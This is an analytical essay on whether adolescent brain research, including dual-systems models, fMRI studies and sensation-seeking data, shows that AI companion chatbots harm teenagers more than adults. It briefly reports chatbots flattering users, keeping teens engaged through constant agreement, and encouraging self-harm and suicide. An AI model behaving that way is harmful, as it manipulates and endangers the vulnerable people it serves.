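# What adolescent reward-sensitivity research can and cannot establish about harm from AI companions

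## The claim that chatbots exploit the adolescent brain

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Psychologists, doctors, campaigners and lawmakers in the United States argue that such chatbots endanger teenagers more than adults because of how the brain develops. They say the desire for attention and approval grows strong around puberty, years before self-restraint catches up. Mitchell Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), made this argument on the association's behalf to a US Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025.

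In his testimony *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) said that regions deep in the brain that produce a craving for attention, visibility and positive feedback mature rapidly at the onset of puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which handles impulse control and long-term planning, does not fully mature until the mid-20s. In the years between, he said, adolescents pursue social approval with "all gas pedal and weak brakes". He described chatbots and social media, with their likes, flattery and constant availability, as "exquisitely engineered to exploit this biological vulnerability". He also said that chatbots' incessant agreement keeps teenagers talking for as long as possible, and that those with poor social skills retreat to the chatbot, get less practice with people, meet more rejection and retreat again.

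Character.AI, Replika and Nomi are built for companionship and offer characters that express affection and adapt to the user's mood. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* describes companion AI as built to act like a person with whom the user can have a relationship, and places it within a wider group of general-purpose chatbots that people often use for emotional support. In practice the boundary is loose. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, according to his parents' lawsuit. It suits the argument better to define a companion by its use than by its marketing, because a teenager can get attention and praise from either kind of product.

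Prinstein was using his car metaphor before he turned to chatbots. In 2023, when the subject was social media, the NZ Herald quoted him on a brain with "a hypersensitive gas pedal" and "relatively low-functioning brakes". He used a stronger version in February 2026, when Prinstein (2026), in *Protecting Our Children Online*, told Kansas legislators that young people who crave social attention are "all gas pedal with no brakes". He was more careful about chatbots themselves, saying that their flattery "likely" activates the same circuitry as likes on social media. Casey and Caudle (2013), in *The Teenage Brain*, had already warned against reading such slogans too broadly. They wrote that "all gasoline, no brakes, and no steering wheel" fits teenagers in heated situations better than in calm ones, where they seem able to decide rationally. By that distinction, the metaphor may well fit a late-night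 exchange with a simulated girlfriend, but probably not a request for help with algebra.

Other versions of the argument differ in emphasis. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped the nonprofit Common Sense Media test three companion apps, emphasizes immature self-control. In Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, she said that simulated intimacy is especially potent for young people because the prefrontal cortex is still developing. The neurologist Frances Jensen told Levine, in *How AI Chatbots Can Affect Teen Mental Health*, that developing brains make teenagers "even more vulnerable than adults to technology". The AI developer and former teacher McLean, in *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, suggested that companions "may also be rewiring the brain's reward system", so that real relationships come to seem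 dull. Prinstein starts from a sensitivity that teenagers already have, whereas McLean supposes that the chatbot alters it. She also acknowledged that researchers have published little on how companions affect teenagers.

### The brain regions and how researchers measure them

The "gas pedal" in these accounts is mainly the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards such as money or approval. Many studies report results for one part of it, the nucleus accumbens. The "brakes" are the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Diamond (2001), in *Prefrontal Cortex Development and Development*, explains that people appear to need the prefrontal cortex when a task is new or complicated, such as when they must hold information in mind and use it to act against their natural inclination. This region changes significantly as early as the first year of life but fully matures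 only in young adulthood. Both regions have more than one function. The striatum is also involved in learning and movement, so a strong response there is not by itself a measurement of craving.

Most of what researchers know about how these regions work in living teenagers comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. When nerve cells in a region become more active, extra blood flows in over the next few seconds and brings more oxygen than the cells use. Oxygen-rich blood has different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, so the scanner's signal from that region rises slightly. The raw signal means little on its own, so researchers give each participant a task with at least two conditions and subtract the response in one from the response in the other. Sherman et al. (2016) did this in *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, using photographs that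 seemed to have many or few likes.

To show that adolescents are especially sensitive to approval, researchers must also compare them with adults. If the difference in brain response between many likes and few likes is just as large in adults, the response isn't specific to adolescence. Even a real age difference needs interpretation, because imaging data are an indirect "readout" of emotional and regulatory processes, as Somerville (2013) puts it in the review *The Teenage Brain*. A larger signal in the striatum could reflect more pleasure, stronger anticipation or closer attention, and researchers need behavioural data or self-reports to tell these apart.

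### The sources behind the testimony

In his Senate testimony, Prinstein cites three works to support his account of the adolescent brain. He uses the 2016 experiment on likes for the early maturing of the reward regions, a 2002 book chapter by Adele Diamond for the late maturing of the prefrontal cortex, and Somerville's review for the vulnerability that follows. All three appeared at least six years before ChatGPT was released. His sentence about exploitation, which extends the argument from brains to chatbots, has no citation of its own.

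The three works also differ in how well they support the statements he cites them for. The broad timing in Diamond's work fits what he says about the prefrontal cortex. The experiment on likes fits its statement less well. Sherman and colleagues recruited 34 teenagers aged 13 to 18, with no children or adults for comparison, and left it to future research whether the response to social reward is particularly strong in adolescence. Elsewhere in the testimony, Prinstein cites a follow-up, *Peer Influence Via Instagram* (Sherman, Greenfield and colleagues, 2018), which included college students up to age 21 but still no children or older adults.

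Somerville argues that adolescents are unusually sensitive to social evaluation, and some of the studies in her review compare ages directly. The clearest findings from those studies concern rejection and scrutiny. Adolescents' mood fell further than adults' when other players excluded them from a virtual ball game, and adolescents reported more embarrassment than children or adults when they believed a peer was watching them on video. A chatbot that praises its user offers something closer to acceptance, and the evidence on that was thinner. Adolescents felt better after a desirable peer accepted them, but Somerville wrote that nobody yet knew whether the boost was larger or smaller at other ages. In one experiment she describes, activity in the striatum while participants awaited positive feedback increased with age, from children through adolescents to adults. She called models of the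 underlying mechanism "tentative".

Prinstein's sources on chatbots themselves are more recent. For the statement that relationships with chatbots are flattering, deceptive and disproportionately powerful for teenagers, he cites a 2025 preprint on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. For the association between companionship use and loneliness in adolescents, he cites an unpublished manuscript whose title refers to young adults. He counts everyone from about 10 to 25 as an adolescent, which reduces the mismatch. The APA's health advisory on AI uses the same range and, according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025), describes age as "not a foolproof marker for maturity". Under so wide a definition, a study of university students can pass for evidence about 13-year-olds as well as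 24-year-olds.

Prinstein told the senators that research on adolescent development was enough to identify the urgent risks. He did not claim that long-term studies of chatbots exist, and he asked Congress to fund longitudinal research, which follows the same people over years. He is extrapolating from what psychologists know about teenagers to a product that few psychologists have studied. That can be a sensible basis for precaution, but how well it explains the way harm comes about depends on how sound the steps are between the research on teenagers and the chatbots.

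### Five links and the evidence each one needs

The argument has five steps:

1. Reward sensitivity peaks in adolescence. *The Teenage Brain*, a 2013 review of research on the striatum, treats heightened reward sensitivity as characteristic of the period. To establish a peak, researchers must apply the same measure to children, adolescents and adults, or follow the same people through all three stages. Somerville separates a response that is strongest in adolescence from one that climbs steadily with age and from one that rises fast and then largely persists. A sample made up only of teenagers cannot distinguish the three.

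2. Cognitive control lags behind. This calls for measures of control across the same ages, and for proof that control reaches its adult level well after reward sensitivity has surged. Much depends on which ability the researchers choose. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Should the Science of Adolescent Brain Development Inform Public Policy?*, brain systems for basic cognition mature by mid-adolescence, while those for self-regulation take longer.

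3. The gap causes risky behaviour. Two average curves on a graph cannot show this, since the teenagers with the strongest response to reward may also have the best control. Researchers need both measures from the same individuals, and need to find that those with the widest gap later take more risks than either measure alone would predict. They must also allow for opportunity. Teenagers gain money, freedom and unsupervised time at just the ages in question.

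4. A chatbot's attention is a social reward of the relevant kind. Prinstein's own examples of social reward are attention, visibility and positive feedback "from peers". A chatbot is not a peer, and its approval does nothing for a teenager's standing at school. The direct test would give adolescents the same praise from a chatbot and from a person their own age, then compare their responses and their wish to come back for more. Adults would have to take the same test, because a reward that works equally well on everyone gives no reason for special concern about the young.

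5. Adolescents therefore suffer more harm than adults. Here the evidence has to take the form of an age-by-exposure interaction, a difference between age groups in the size of the effect:

(harm in exposed teenagers − harm in unexposed teenagers) − (harm in exposed adults − harm in unexposed adults) > 0

Invented figures can illustrate the last requirement. Suppose that 14 in every 100 teenagers who use a companion heavily become depressed, compared with 10 in every 100 similar teenagers who do not, and that the figures for adults are 9 and 5. Teenagers have higher rates of depression with or without heavy use, but heavy use adds four cases per hundred at either age, so these figures show no special developmental risk. In relative terms, heavy use raises the rate more for adults, by 80 per cent compared with 40 per cent for teenagers.

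Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of being true (0.8⁵). That figure applies only to this argument. Teenagers could still come to more harm than adults for some other reason, even if the account of reward and control is wrong.

### Three conclusions of increasing strength

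People often conflate three claims: that chatbots harm some teenagers, that they harm teenagers more than adults, and that adolescent reward sensitivity causes that difference. Each claim after the first includes the previous one and adds to it.

Showing that chatbots harm some teenagers does not require neuroscience. A few well-documented cases would be enough if investigators could establish that the conversations contributed to the outcome. Stanford University's interview with Vasan mentions a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a companion. His mother's lawsuit contains allegations, not findings, but a case like this could settle the point. Tests of the products could also settle it. When Vasan's collaborators posed as teenagers, they easily drew the companions into inappropriate talk about sex, self-harm and violence, which would be alarming regardless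 of how the ventral striatum works in adolescence.

Cases of this kind cannot show that teenagers fare worse than adults. Vasan also described Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcast host with no existing mental health condition, whose companion suggested methods of suicide and encouraged him. The two cases are evidence that the products are dangerous at both ages, but they do not measure how much the danger differs. McLean asks what will happen to 13-year-olds if people "with mature brains and life experiences" form intense bonds with companions. That worry, though natural, assumes that vulnerability falls with age, which is the point in dispute. An isolated adult might rely on a chatbot more than a teenager who sees classmates every day.

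Even a well-established age difference in harm would not show that reward sensitivity causes it. Teenagers also have less experience of relationships, and they may be more likely to believe a chatbot that claims to be a therapist. In the appendix to his Senate testimony, Prinstein lists four harms to adolescents but attributes only one, the erosion of social skills, to the mismatch between reward and control. He attributes the others to deceptive design, misplaced trust in machines, and the effect of constant agreement on an identity that is still forming. To isolate the role of reward sensitivity, researchers would have to find that teenagers who respond more strongly to reward are harmed more by the same exposure, and that the gap in harm between teenagers and adults narrows after controlling for this trait.

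## What the dual-systems and imbalance models predict

Psychologists developed the idea of a gap between reward and control to explain why teenagers who understand a risk so often take it anyway. In *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking*, Steinberg (2008) concluded that about 25 years of research had found very little evidence that flawed reasoning explains behavior such as drunk driving and unprotected sex. Sixteen-year-olds reason about as well as adults, are no worse at perceiving risks, and, like adults, tend to overestimate them.

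Lessons about risk had not helped much either. Nearly all American adolescents had received some teaching about smoking, drinking, drugs and sex. Yet in a national survey that Steinberg cites, nearly 30 per cent of high-school students said that in the previous year they had ridden with a driver who had been drinking, and more than a quarter reported repeated binge drinking. Steinberg argued that such behaviour has social and emotional causes, and that more information would therefore do little to change it.

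Casey, Getz and Galvan (2008) pointed out in *The adolescent brain* that an immature prefrontal cortex cannot by itself explain why recklessness peaks in adolescence. Children have even less mature control than teenagers, so if weak control were the only cause, children should be at least as reckless. Something else has to increase at adolescence to explain the peak. The same objection applies to any argument about chatbots that relies only on the late development of the prefrontal cortex, as Vasan's does. That argument implies that a nine-year-old should be in more danger than a fifteen-year-old, which may be true but doesn't identify a risk specific to adolescence.

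### Four versions of the gap

In Steinberg's dual systems model, reward-seeking surges around puberty. He attributes this to changes in the brain's dopamine system, the chemical signalling that helps make rewards attractive. Reward-seeking rises quickly, probably peaks around age 15 and then declines. Cognitive control improves gradually into the mid-20s, as the prefrontal cortex sheds unused connections and strengthens its links with other regions. Steinberg also argues that approval from peers engages some of the same brain regions as other rewards, and that hormonal changes at puberty make adolescents more attentive to their peers.

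Like Casey and Caudle, Steinberg distinguishes heated situations from calm ones. He describes an experiment he ran with Gardner, in which three groups with average ages of 14, 20 and 34 played a driving game either alone or with two friends present. Players earned more points the longer they kept driving after a traffic light turned yellow, but lost everything if they hit a wall. When alone, all three groups took similar risks. Having friends present doubled risk-taking in the youngest group and raised it by half in the middle group, but had no effect on the oldest. Steinberg's model therefore predicts a large age difference when teenagers are excited or with friends, and little or none when they are calm and alone. He described much of what scientists wrote about the brain and adolescent behaviour, including a fair amount of his own article, as "reasonable speculation".

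Casey and colleagues' maturational imbalance model has the same early rise in reward responses and slow growth of control as Steinberg's dual-systems model. *The Dual Systems Model* (Shulman, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes reward responses in Casey's model as levelling off in mid-adolescence and staying at that level into adulthood, while control catches up. In Steinberg's model, reward responses decline independently of control, whereas in Casey's, growing control makes the reward system less excitable.

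The plateau does not fit easily with some of Casey and colleagues' evidence. Their 2008 paper describes both systems as fully mature in adults, but also reports that adolescents' nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to an expected reward than adults' did. Perhaps the plateau refers to the capacity to respond, and adult control dampens the response that a scanner detects. If so, it would be hard to distinguish this model from Steinberg's using brain scans alone. Casey later turned to more detailed accounts based on brain circuits, in *Beyond Simple Models of Self-Control to Circuit-Based Accounts of Adolescent Behavior* (2015).

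In Luna and Wright's driven dual systems model, reward responses rise and fall as they do in Steinberg's model, but self-control levels off in mid-adolescence. Under this model, a 16-year-old may have nearly as much self-control as an adult and still be overwhelmed by an unusually strong attraction to reward. Shulman and colleagues note that Luciana and Collins make a similar argument, based on adolescents' adult-like performance on tests of control that involve no emotion.

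Ernst's triadic model adds a third system, centred on the amygdala, which handles emotional intensity and the avoidance of harm. According to *fMRI investigation of response inhibition, emotion, impulsivity, and clinical high-risk behavior*, the model predicts that adolescents have stronger signals to approach a reward, weaker signals to avoid harm, and incomplete regulation by the prefrontal cortex. Two teenagers with the same reward sensitivity and control could therefore behave differently because one is more afraid. Ernst also speculates that the third system might make waiting feel worse, and so encourage impulsive choices. Shulman and colleagues found the model appealing but left it out of their review because there was little evidence that the avoidance system helps explain adolescent risk-taking.

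### The curves in numbers

The table uses invented scores from 0 to 10 to show the shapes of three of the models. The gap is reward minus control, so a positive gap means reward is stronger. Ernst's model would need a third row of scores for avoidance.

| Model | Score | Age 12 | Age 15 | Age 18 | Age 24 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dual systems (Steinberg) | Reward | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| | Control | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
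| | Gap | +2 | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Maturational imbalance (Casey) | Reward | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | Control | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| | Gap | +2 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Driven dual systems (Luna and Wright) | Reward | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| | Control | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Gap | +2 | +3 | +2 | 0 |

Steinberg's and Casey's models predict the same scores for reward and control at age 15. By 24, control is much higher than reward in Steinberg's model, while the two are equal in Casey's. In *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* (2021), Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues tested these competing predictions on 7,558 Americans aged 12 to 25. They found three patterns of development, none of which matched either model's prediction.

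If a chatbot's praise works as a reward, the two models predict different responses in adults. On Casey's curve, a 24-year-old would find the praise as rewarding as a 15-year-old does but would be better able to close the app. On Steinberg's, the 24-year-old would be better able to close the app and would also find the praise less rewarding. An experiment in which teenagers and adults enjoyed the praise equally would therefore count against Steinberg's model but not necessarily against Casey's.

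With these numbers, Luna and Wright's driven dual systems model produces the same gaps as Casey's model for a different reason. In Casey's model, control catches up with a strong response to reward. In Luna and Wright's, control stops rising at 15, and the response to reward falls back to its level. Researchers who measured only the gap could not tell which had happened.

The models specify the shapes of the curves, but not how many points on a test of impulse control equal one point on a scale of reward sensitivity. Adding two points to every control score would leave the shapes unchanged, but would shrink the gap between reward and control at age 15 from three points to one and put control ahead of reward for 24-year-olds in Casey's model. The age at which control overtakes reward therefore depends partly on how researchers scale their measures.

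A common remedy is to standardize both scores by expressing each as a distance from the average. Doing this separately at each age would set every age group's average to zero and erase the curves the models describe. Meisel, Fosco and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the gap*, recommend pooling the scores from all ages first. This preserves growth over time, but a gap of zero then means only that a person is equally far above or below the sample's average on both measures.

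### Turning the gap into a formula

To test whether the gap leads to risky behaviour, researchers have to express it mathematically. Let R be a person's reward sensitivity, for which many studies substitute self-reported sensation seeking, and let C be cognitive control. The most literal version subtracts one from the other:

Risk = b0 + b(R − C)

Here b0 is a baseline and b is the amount of extra risk that comes with each point of the gap. A more flexible version gives each score its own weight and adds a term for the two multiplied together:

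Risk = b0 + b1R + b2C + b3RC

Multiplying out the difference score gives b0 + bR − bC, which is the flexible equation with b1 = b, b2 = −b and b3 = 0. Using it means assuming that one more point of reward sensitivity raises risk by exactly as much as one more point of control lowers it. Researchers can check this assumption, and in one study of people aged 12 to 28 that Meisel and colleagues discuss, the weights for sensation seeking and impulse control were nearly equal and opposite, at 0.23 and −0.25.

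Consider two teenagers. Ana scores 8 for reward and 6 for control, while Ben scores 4 and 2. Both have a gap of 2, so the difference score gives them the same predicted risk, whatever the values of b0 and b. Under the flexible equation, Ana's predicted risk minus Ben's is

4b1 + 4b2 + 40b3

which is zero only if b1 + b2 + 10b3 = 0. Take b0 = 1, b1 = 0.6, b2 = −0.2 and b3 = 0. Ana's predicted risk is then 4.6 and Ben's is 3.0, because reward sensitivity counts for more than control. Now change b3 to −0.05, so that control weakens the effect of reward. Each point of reward now adds 0.5 to Ben's risk but only 0.3 to Ana's, and the order reverses: Ana's predicted risk falls to 2.2 and Ben's to 2.6.

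Meisel and colleagues use a similar example, with three invented teenagers, to argue that a regression with an interaction term does not properly test the imbalance hypothesis. They reason that if the gap is what matters, people with the same gap should have the same predicted risk. They consider the difference score the strongest method researchers had used until then, provided its assumptions hold. Their printed formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which cannot be what the theory requires. Taken literally, it would assign the same risk to a teenager whose control exceeds reward by two points as to one whose reward exceeds control by two points.

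Their argument depends on equating "imbalance" with subtraction, but the original theory is looser. Steinberg wrote that adolescent risk-taking can be explained as "the product of an interaction" between the two networks. Prinstein's car metaphor also suggests multiplication more than subtraction, since weak brakes matter little in a car that is barely moving. A difference score gives a teenager with scores of 2 and 0 the same predicted risk as Ana, even though that teenager has little interest in rewards. Steinberg is unlikely to have meant this.

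The difference score also adds no information to the two scores that go into it, so it can never fit the same data better than an equation that gives R and C separate weights. A study in which the gap predicts drinking may therefore show only that sensation seekers drink more and self-controlled people drink less. Meisel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit in latent difference scores, the more advanced method they recommend. That method separates the gap from measurement error and tracks its growth over at least three rounds of data, but it cannot show whether the gap explains anything beyond the separate effects of reward and control.

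Subtracting one measure from another can also magnify measurement error. Reliability describes how consistently a measure ranks people, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two measures with equal spread each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If they correlate negatively, as they might if sensation seekers tend to have poor impulse control, the difference is more reliable.

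### The behaviours the models were built to explain

Steinberg wanted to explain why adolescents and young adults are more likely than people over 25 to binge drink, smoke, have casual sex, commit crimes and have serious car accidents. Casey and colleagues also include unprotected sex, drug abuse and carrying weapons. They begin with more than 13,000 adolescent deaths a year in the United States, about 70 per cent of them from vehicle crashes, other unintentional injuries, homicide and suicide. Although they count suicide, their proposed mechanism concerns the pull of rewards, and they do not explain how it would lead someone to despair. Researchers still apply these ideas mainly to risk-taking. For example, *Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking*, published in 2025, applies them to the start of heavy drinking.

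Most of these behaviours involve a choice that offers an immediate benefit and a chance of serious harm, but confiding in a chatbot seldom feels risky. A lonely 14-year-old who talks to a companion every evening may be looking for comfort more than excitement, and any harm may build up over months without a single reckless decision. The models do not specify how attachment to a conversation partner forms, whether loneliness makes the partner's attention more rewarding, or when frequent use becomes dependence. *Sketching the Power of Machine Learning to Decrypt a Neural Systems Model* says that social processes deserve to count as a further domain of adolescent behaviour, but that the triadic model does not yet include them.

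Steinberg discusses social bonding, but he uses it to explain why friends encourage risk-taking. In his driving experiment, teenagers who were alone took no more risks than adults. Teenagers typically use AI companions alone, so his model predicts a special danger only with the further assumption that either the chatbot counts as company or the conversation is exciting enough to have the same effect.

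A strong response to reward does not imply harm either. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013), a reply to critics, calls the model "agnostic" about whether the changes in the brain lead to good or bad outcomes. The same sensitivity might lead one teenager to take drugs and another to work harder at school or try to win people's admiration. By the same logic, it could draw a teenager away from a chatbot and towards friends whose approval matters more to them. The models do not predict whether spending more time with the chatbot is harmful.

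### What would count against the models

Critics have complained that the models are too vague to fail a test. Some of their predictions are nonetheless specific enough to be wrong:

- **Reward sensitivity does not rise in adolescence.** If the same measure showed no increase between childhood and the mid-teens, all four models would be in trouble. If it rose and then stayed high into adulthood, that would favour Casey's version over the other three.
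- **Control matures early.** Adult-level control at 15, including in emotional situations, would contradict Steinberg and Casey but suit Luna and Wright.
- **Excitement and company make no difference.** Steinberg's model would lose one of its main supports if friends increased risk-taking just as much in adults as in teenagers.
- **Changes in the gap do not precede changes in behaviour.** If teenagers took no more risks as their gap widened, given similar opportunities, the models would fail to explain behaviour even if the curves were right.
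- **Avoidance of harm is as strong in adolescents as in adults.** This would count against the part of the triadic model that sets it apart, while leaving the others untouched.

Two defences make the models harder to refute, and the first concerns opportunity. Binge drinking is most common in the early 20s, several years after the predicted peak in risk-taking. Shulman and colleagues reply that the model describes the propensity to take risks, and that older people have more opportunity, including legal access to alcohol. They predict that if 15-year-olds could legally drive, buy alcohol and enter casinos, they would crash, binge drink and gamble more than people in their early 20s. The reply is reasonable, but nobody will run that experiment. Chatbots might offer a fairer comparison, at least where companies do not enforce age limits, because a phone gives a 15-year-old much the same access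 as a 21-year-old.

The other defence concerns brain scans. Strang and colleagues argue that adolescents should show less prefrontal activity than adults when a task measures people's tendency to use control, and more when it measures how efficiently they use it, so either pattern can indicate immaturity. The distinction may be sound, but Strang and colleagues concede that it is hard to know which a given task measures. Unless researchers decide that before they see the scans, almost any age difference in prefrontal activity could count as support.

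## Whether reward sensitivity peaks and when self-control matures

Questionnaires provide the clearest evidence that something like reward sensitivity rises and falls during adolescence. Most of them measure sensation seeking, a liking for new, exciting or risky experiences. Meeus and colleagues reviewed studies that followed the same young people over time with questionnaires, behavioural tasks or brain scans. The results of all but one were consistent with a rise from early to middle adolescence and a decline afterwards, although most studies covered only part of the period between childhood and adulthood.

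The age of the peak is less certain. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed young people from age 11 to 20, with more than 1,100 answering at each of five ages. On a scale from 2 to 8, average sensation seeking rose from 3.69 at age 11 to 4.40 at 15, then fell to 4.00 at 20. The peak at 15 matches the timing in Steinberg's dual systems model, but when Steinberg tested the model in eleven countries, the peak came at 19.

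### Two curves from eleven countries

Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017), in *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, tested 5,105 people aged 10 to 30, once each, in countries including Kenya, Jordan, China, Sweden and the United States. They used three proxies for sensation seeking: six true-or-false statements about thrills and novelty, a driving game with traffic lights, and a card game in which players could learn which decks made money.

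Another three measures stood for self-regulation, the team's broader term for cognitive control. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, such as "BLUE" printed in yellow. Participants also answered six statements about planning and solved puzzles that involved moving balls between rods. In the puzzles, a longer pause before the first move counted as better impulse control. The averages by age were:

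| Measure | 10–11 | 12–13 | 14–15 | 16–17 | 18–21 | 22–25 | 26–30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-reported sensation seeking (0–100) | 56.0 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 60.1 | 56.2 |
| Traffic lights run (%) | 41.7 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 38.7 |
| Increase in play on winning decks (percentage points) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Stroop accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 92.5 |
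| Self-reported planning (0–100) | 69.6 | 69.8 | 68.2 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| Pause before first move (seconds) | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The team standardized the measures, averaged each set of three and fitted a curve to each average. With x standing for age minus 18, and leaving out the constants, the curves are:

Sensation seeking = 0.35x − 0.19x²

Self-regulation = 2.60x − 0.20x²

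Sensation seeking peaks at x = 0.35 / (2 × 0.19), or about 0.9, just before age 19. Self-regulation peaks at about 24.5. A quadratic curve has to fall as steeply as it rises, so Steinberg and colleagues checked the later years separately. Consistent with the dual systems model, sensation seeking fell between 20 and 30, while self-regulation showed no detectable change after 25.

The gap between the two curves fits the models less well. Subtracting self-regulation from sensation seeking gives −2.25x + 0.01x², which is largest at age 10 and shrinks every year after that, whereas the models predict that the gap is widest in mid-adolescence. It shrinks because self-regulation rises by about 42 points between age 10 and its peak, compared with 15 for sensation seeking. Like any such gap, this one depends on how the two measures are scaled. If a point of sensation seeking counted three times as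 much as a point of self-regulation, the gap would peak at about 16. Two curves of the right shape therefore do not by themselves establish that the imbalance is greatest in the teenage years.

The peak in self-reported sensation seeking is also small. Scores were six points higher at 18–21 than at 26–30, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) of about 28 points, or roughly a third of one question on the six-item scale. Fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds scored almost the same as people in their late 20s. They ran the most traffic lights in the driving game, but by only a few percentage points. Participants took the tests individually, which should reduce age differences according to Steinberg's account, so the differences may be larger among friends.

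Sensation seeking rose and then fell in seven of the eleven countries. It kept rising with age in Jordan and showed no clear age pattern in Sweden, Colombia or Cyprus. The researchers had no ready explanation for these exceptions. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is easy to miss in samples of 300 to 500 people, so the exceptions may not mean that adolescence works differently in those countries.

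The three measures of sensation seeking barely correlate with one another, at 0.03 to 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match. People who like thrills were hardly more likely than others to run a light. Steinberg and colleagues expected weak correlations and point out that all three measures peaked in adolescence. Still, it is doubtful that the three capture a single trait. Someone who plays the winning decks more often over time may be good at learning rather than strongly drawn to rewards.

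Other studies have this problem too. Hunter, Skippen and colleagues (2026), in *Are neural and behavioural measures of cognitive control associated with adaptive*, describe growing evidence that questionnaires and experimental tasks meant to measure the same thing, including reward drive and impulsivity, often do not correlate. Sensation seeking also differs from a lack of self-control. According to *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, people who act without thinking tend to have poorer working memory, but sensation seekers do not. A liking for thrills also differs from a craving for approval, which Prinstein says chatbots exploit.

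### How the striatum responds to money

Brain scans come closer to measuring the "gas pedal" in Prinstein's metaphor. *Raging Hormones* cites longitudinal studies in which the striatum's response to reward increases from early adolescence, peaks in mid-adolescence and then declines. Researchers in the Netherlands scanned people aged 8 to 25 and invited them back two years later. They obtained usable scans from 249 participants the first time and 238 the second. Participants guessed heads or tails to win or lose coins, and the researchers compared how the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded to winning and to losing.

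A curve that rose and then fell fitted the Dutch scans better than a straight line, whether flat or sloping. A more flexible curve, which could have levelled off in adulthood, did no better. That favours Steinberg's model over Casey's, in which reward responses stay high. The evidence for a peak is fairly good, but nobody was scanned more than twice, so the curve from childhood to adulthood combines many two-year stretches from different people.

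The same participants filled in questionnaires about how strongly they respond to rewards, how much they seek fun and how persistently they pursue what they want. The peak appeared in the brain response and in a game that involved inflating a balloon without popping it, but the questionnaire scores did not change with age.

Silverman, Jedd and Luciana published a meta-analysis of 26 fMRI studies in 2015. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* reports that adolescents and adults activated a similar network, including the striatum, but that activation in several of its regions was more likely in adolescents. Such meta-analyses generally pool the locations where studies report activity, so a greater likelihood of activation can mean that studies report a location more consistently, even if the response there is no stronger.

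Such collections also contain less evidence about children, and researchers cannot establish a peak without it. *Spatial migration of human reward processing with functional development* drew on 3,444 participants: 1,831 young adults, 1,059 adolescents and only 554 children.

Other scans showed adolescents responding no more strongly than adults, or less strongly. *Adolescents, Adults and Rewards* (Bjork, Smith and colleagues, 2010) compared 24 adolescents aged 12 to 17 with 24 adults aged 22 to 42. A shape on a screen showed participants how much they could win, from nothing to $5, by pressing a button while a white square was visible. The square appeared for about a quarter of a second. Some seconds later, participants learned whether they had won.

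While they waited to respond for money, the adolescents had a weaker response than the adults in the right nucleus accumbens. When they learned that they had won, the two groups responded about equally. The adolescents were just as fast as the adults and reported just as much excitement, so boredom alone is unlikely to explain the result. The result also largely matched that of a smaller 2004 study by Bjork's team. But the age difference was mild, and it wasn't statistically significant in one of the main analyses. Responses varied more within each age group than between them.

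A larger and more recent comparison also counts against a general adolescent peak. *Neural response to monetary and social rewards in adolescent girls* (2024) reports brain scans of 145 girls and young women aged 14 to 22 and 124 of their biological parents. Monetary and social rewards both activated the striatum, and the response did not differ between reward types or generations.

That counts against the claim that teenagers find reward far more potent than adults do, but it does not prove that the two groups are the same. With groups of this size, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and could easily miss one as small as the difference in self-reported sensation seeking. With two groups of 24, Bjork and colleagues could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The 2024 sample also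 included no children or boys. Its participants were aged 14 to 22, so averaging across them might hide a brief peak at 15.

### Why the scans disagree

Findings differ partly because researchers measure different moments. The blood response that fMRI detects unfolds over several seconds, so it can be hard to distinguish wanting a reward from receiving one. Bjork and colleagues separated the two by varying the delay between the first shape and the result from about 6 to 17 seconds. They also discuss an experiment by Geier and others in which adults had the stronger striatal response when a cue announced the reward, but adolescents had the stronger one later in the same task, as they prepared to act.

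The task also matters. In experiments that found heightened responses in adolescents, participants often gambled, played a simulated slot machine or learned from cartoon pirates which choices paid best. Bjork's task was a plain reaction-time test, and participants knew the possible winnings in advance. Bjork and colleagues suggest that teenagers may respond less than adults to money earned through dull work, and more when the activity is entertaining or the outcome uncertain. They compare winning $10 in a street race with earning it by raking leaves. They also acknowledge that the teenagers may simply have responded less because they were tired or inattentive.

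Hormone studies suggest a similar dependence on context. In the Dutch scans, changes in the nucleus accumbens response were related to changes in testosterone. *Raging Hormones* describes an experiment in which increased testosterone went with a weaker striatal response to a reward that had no bearing on how to complete the task.

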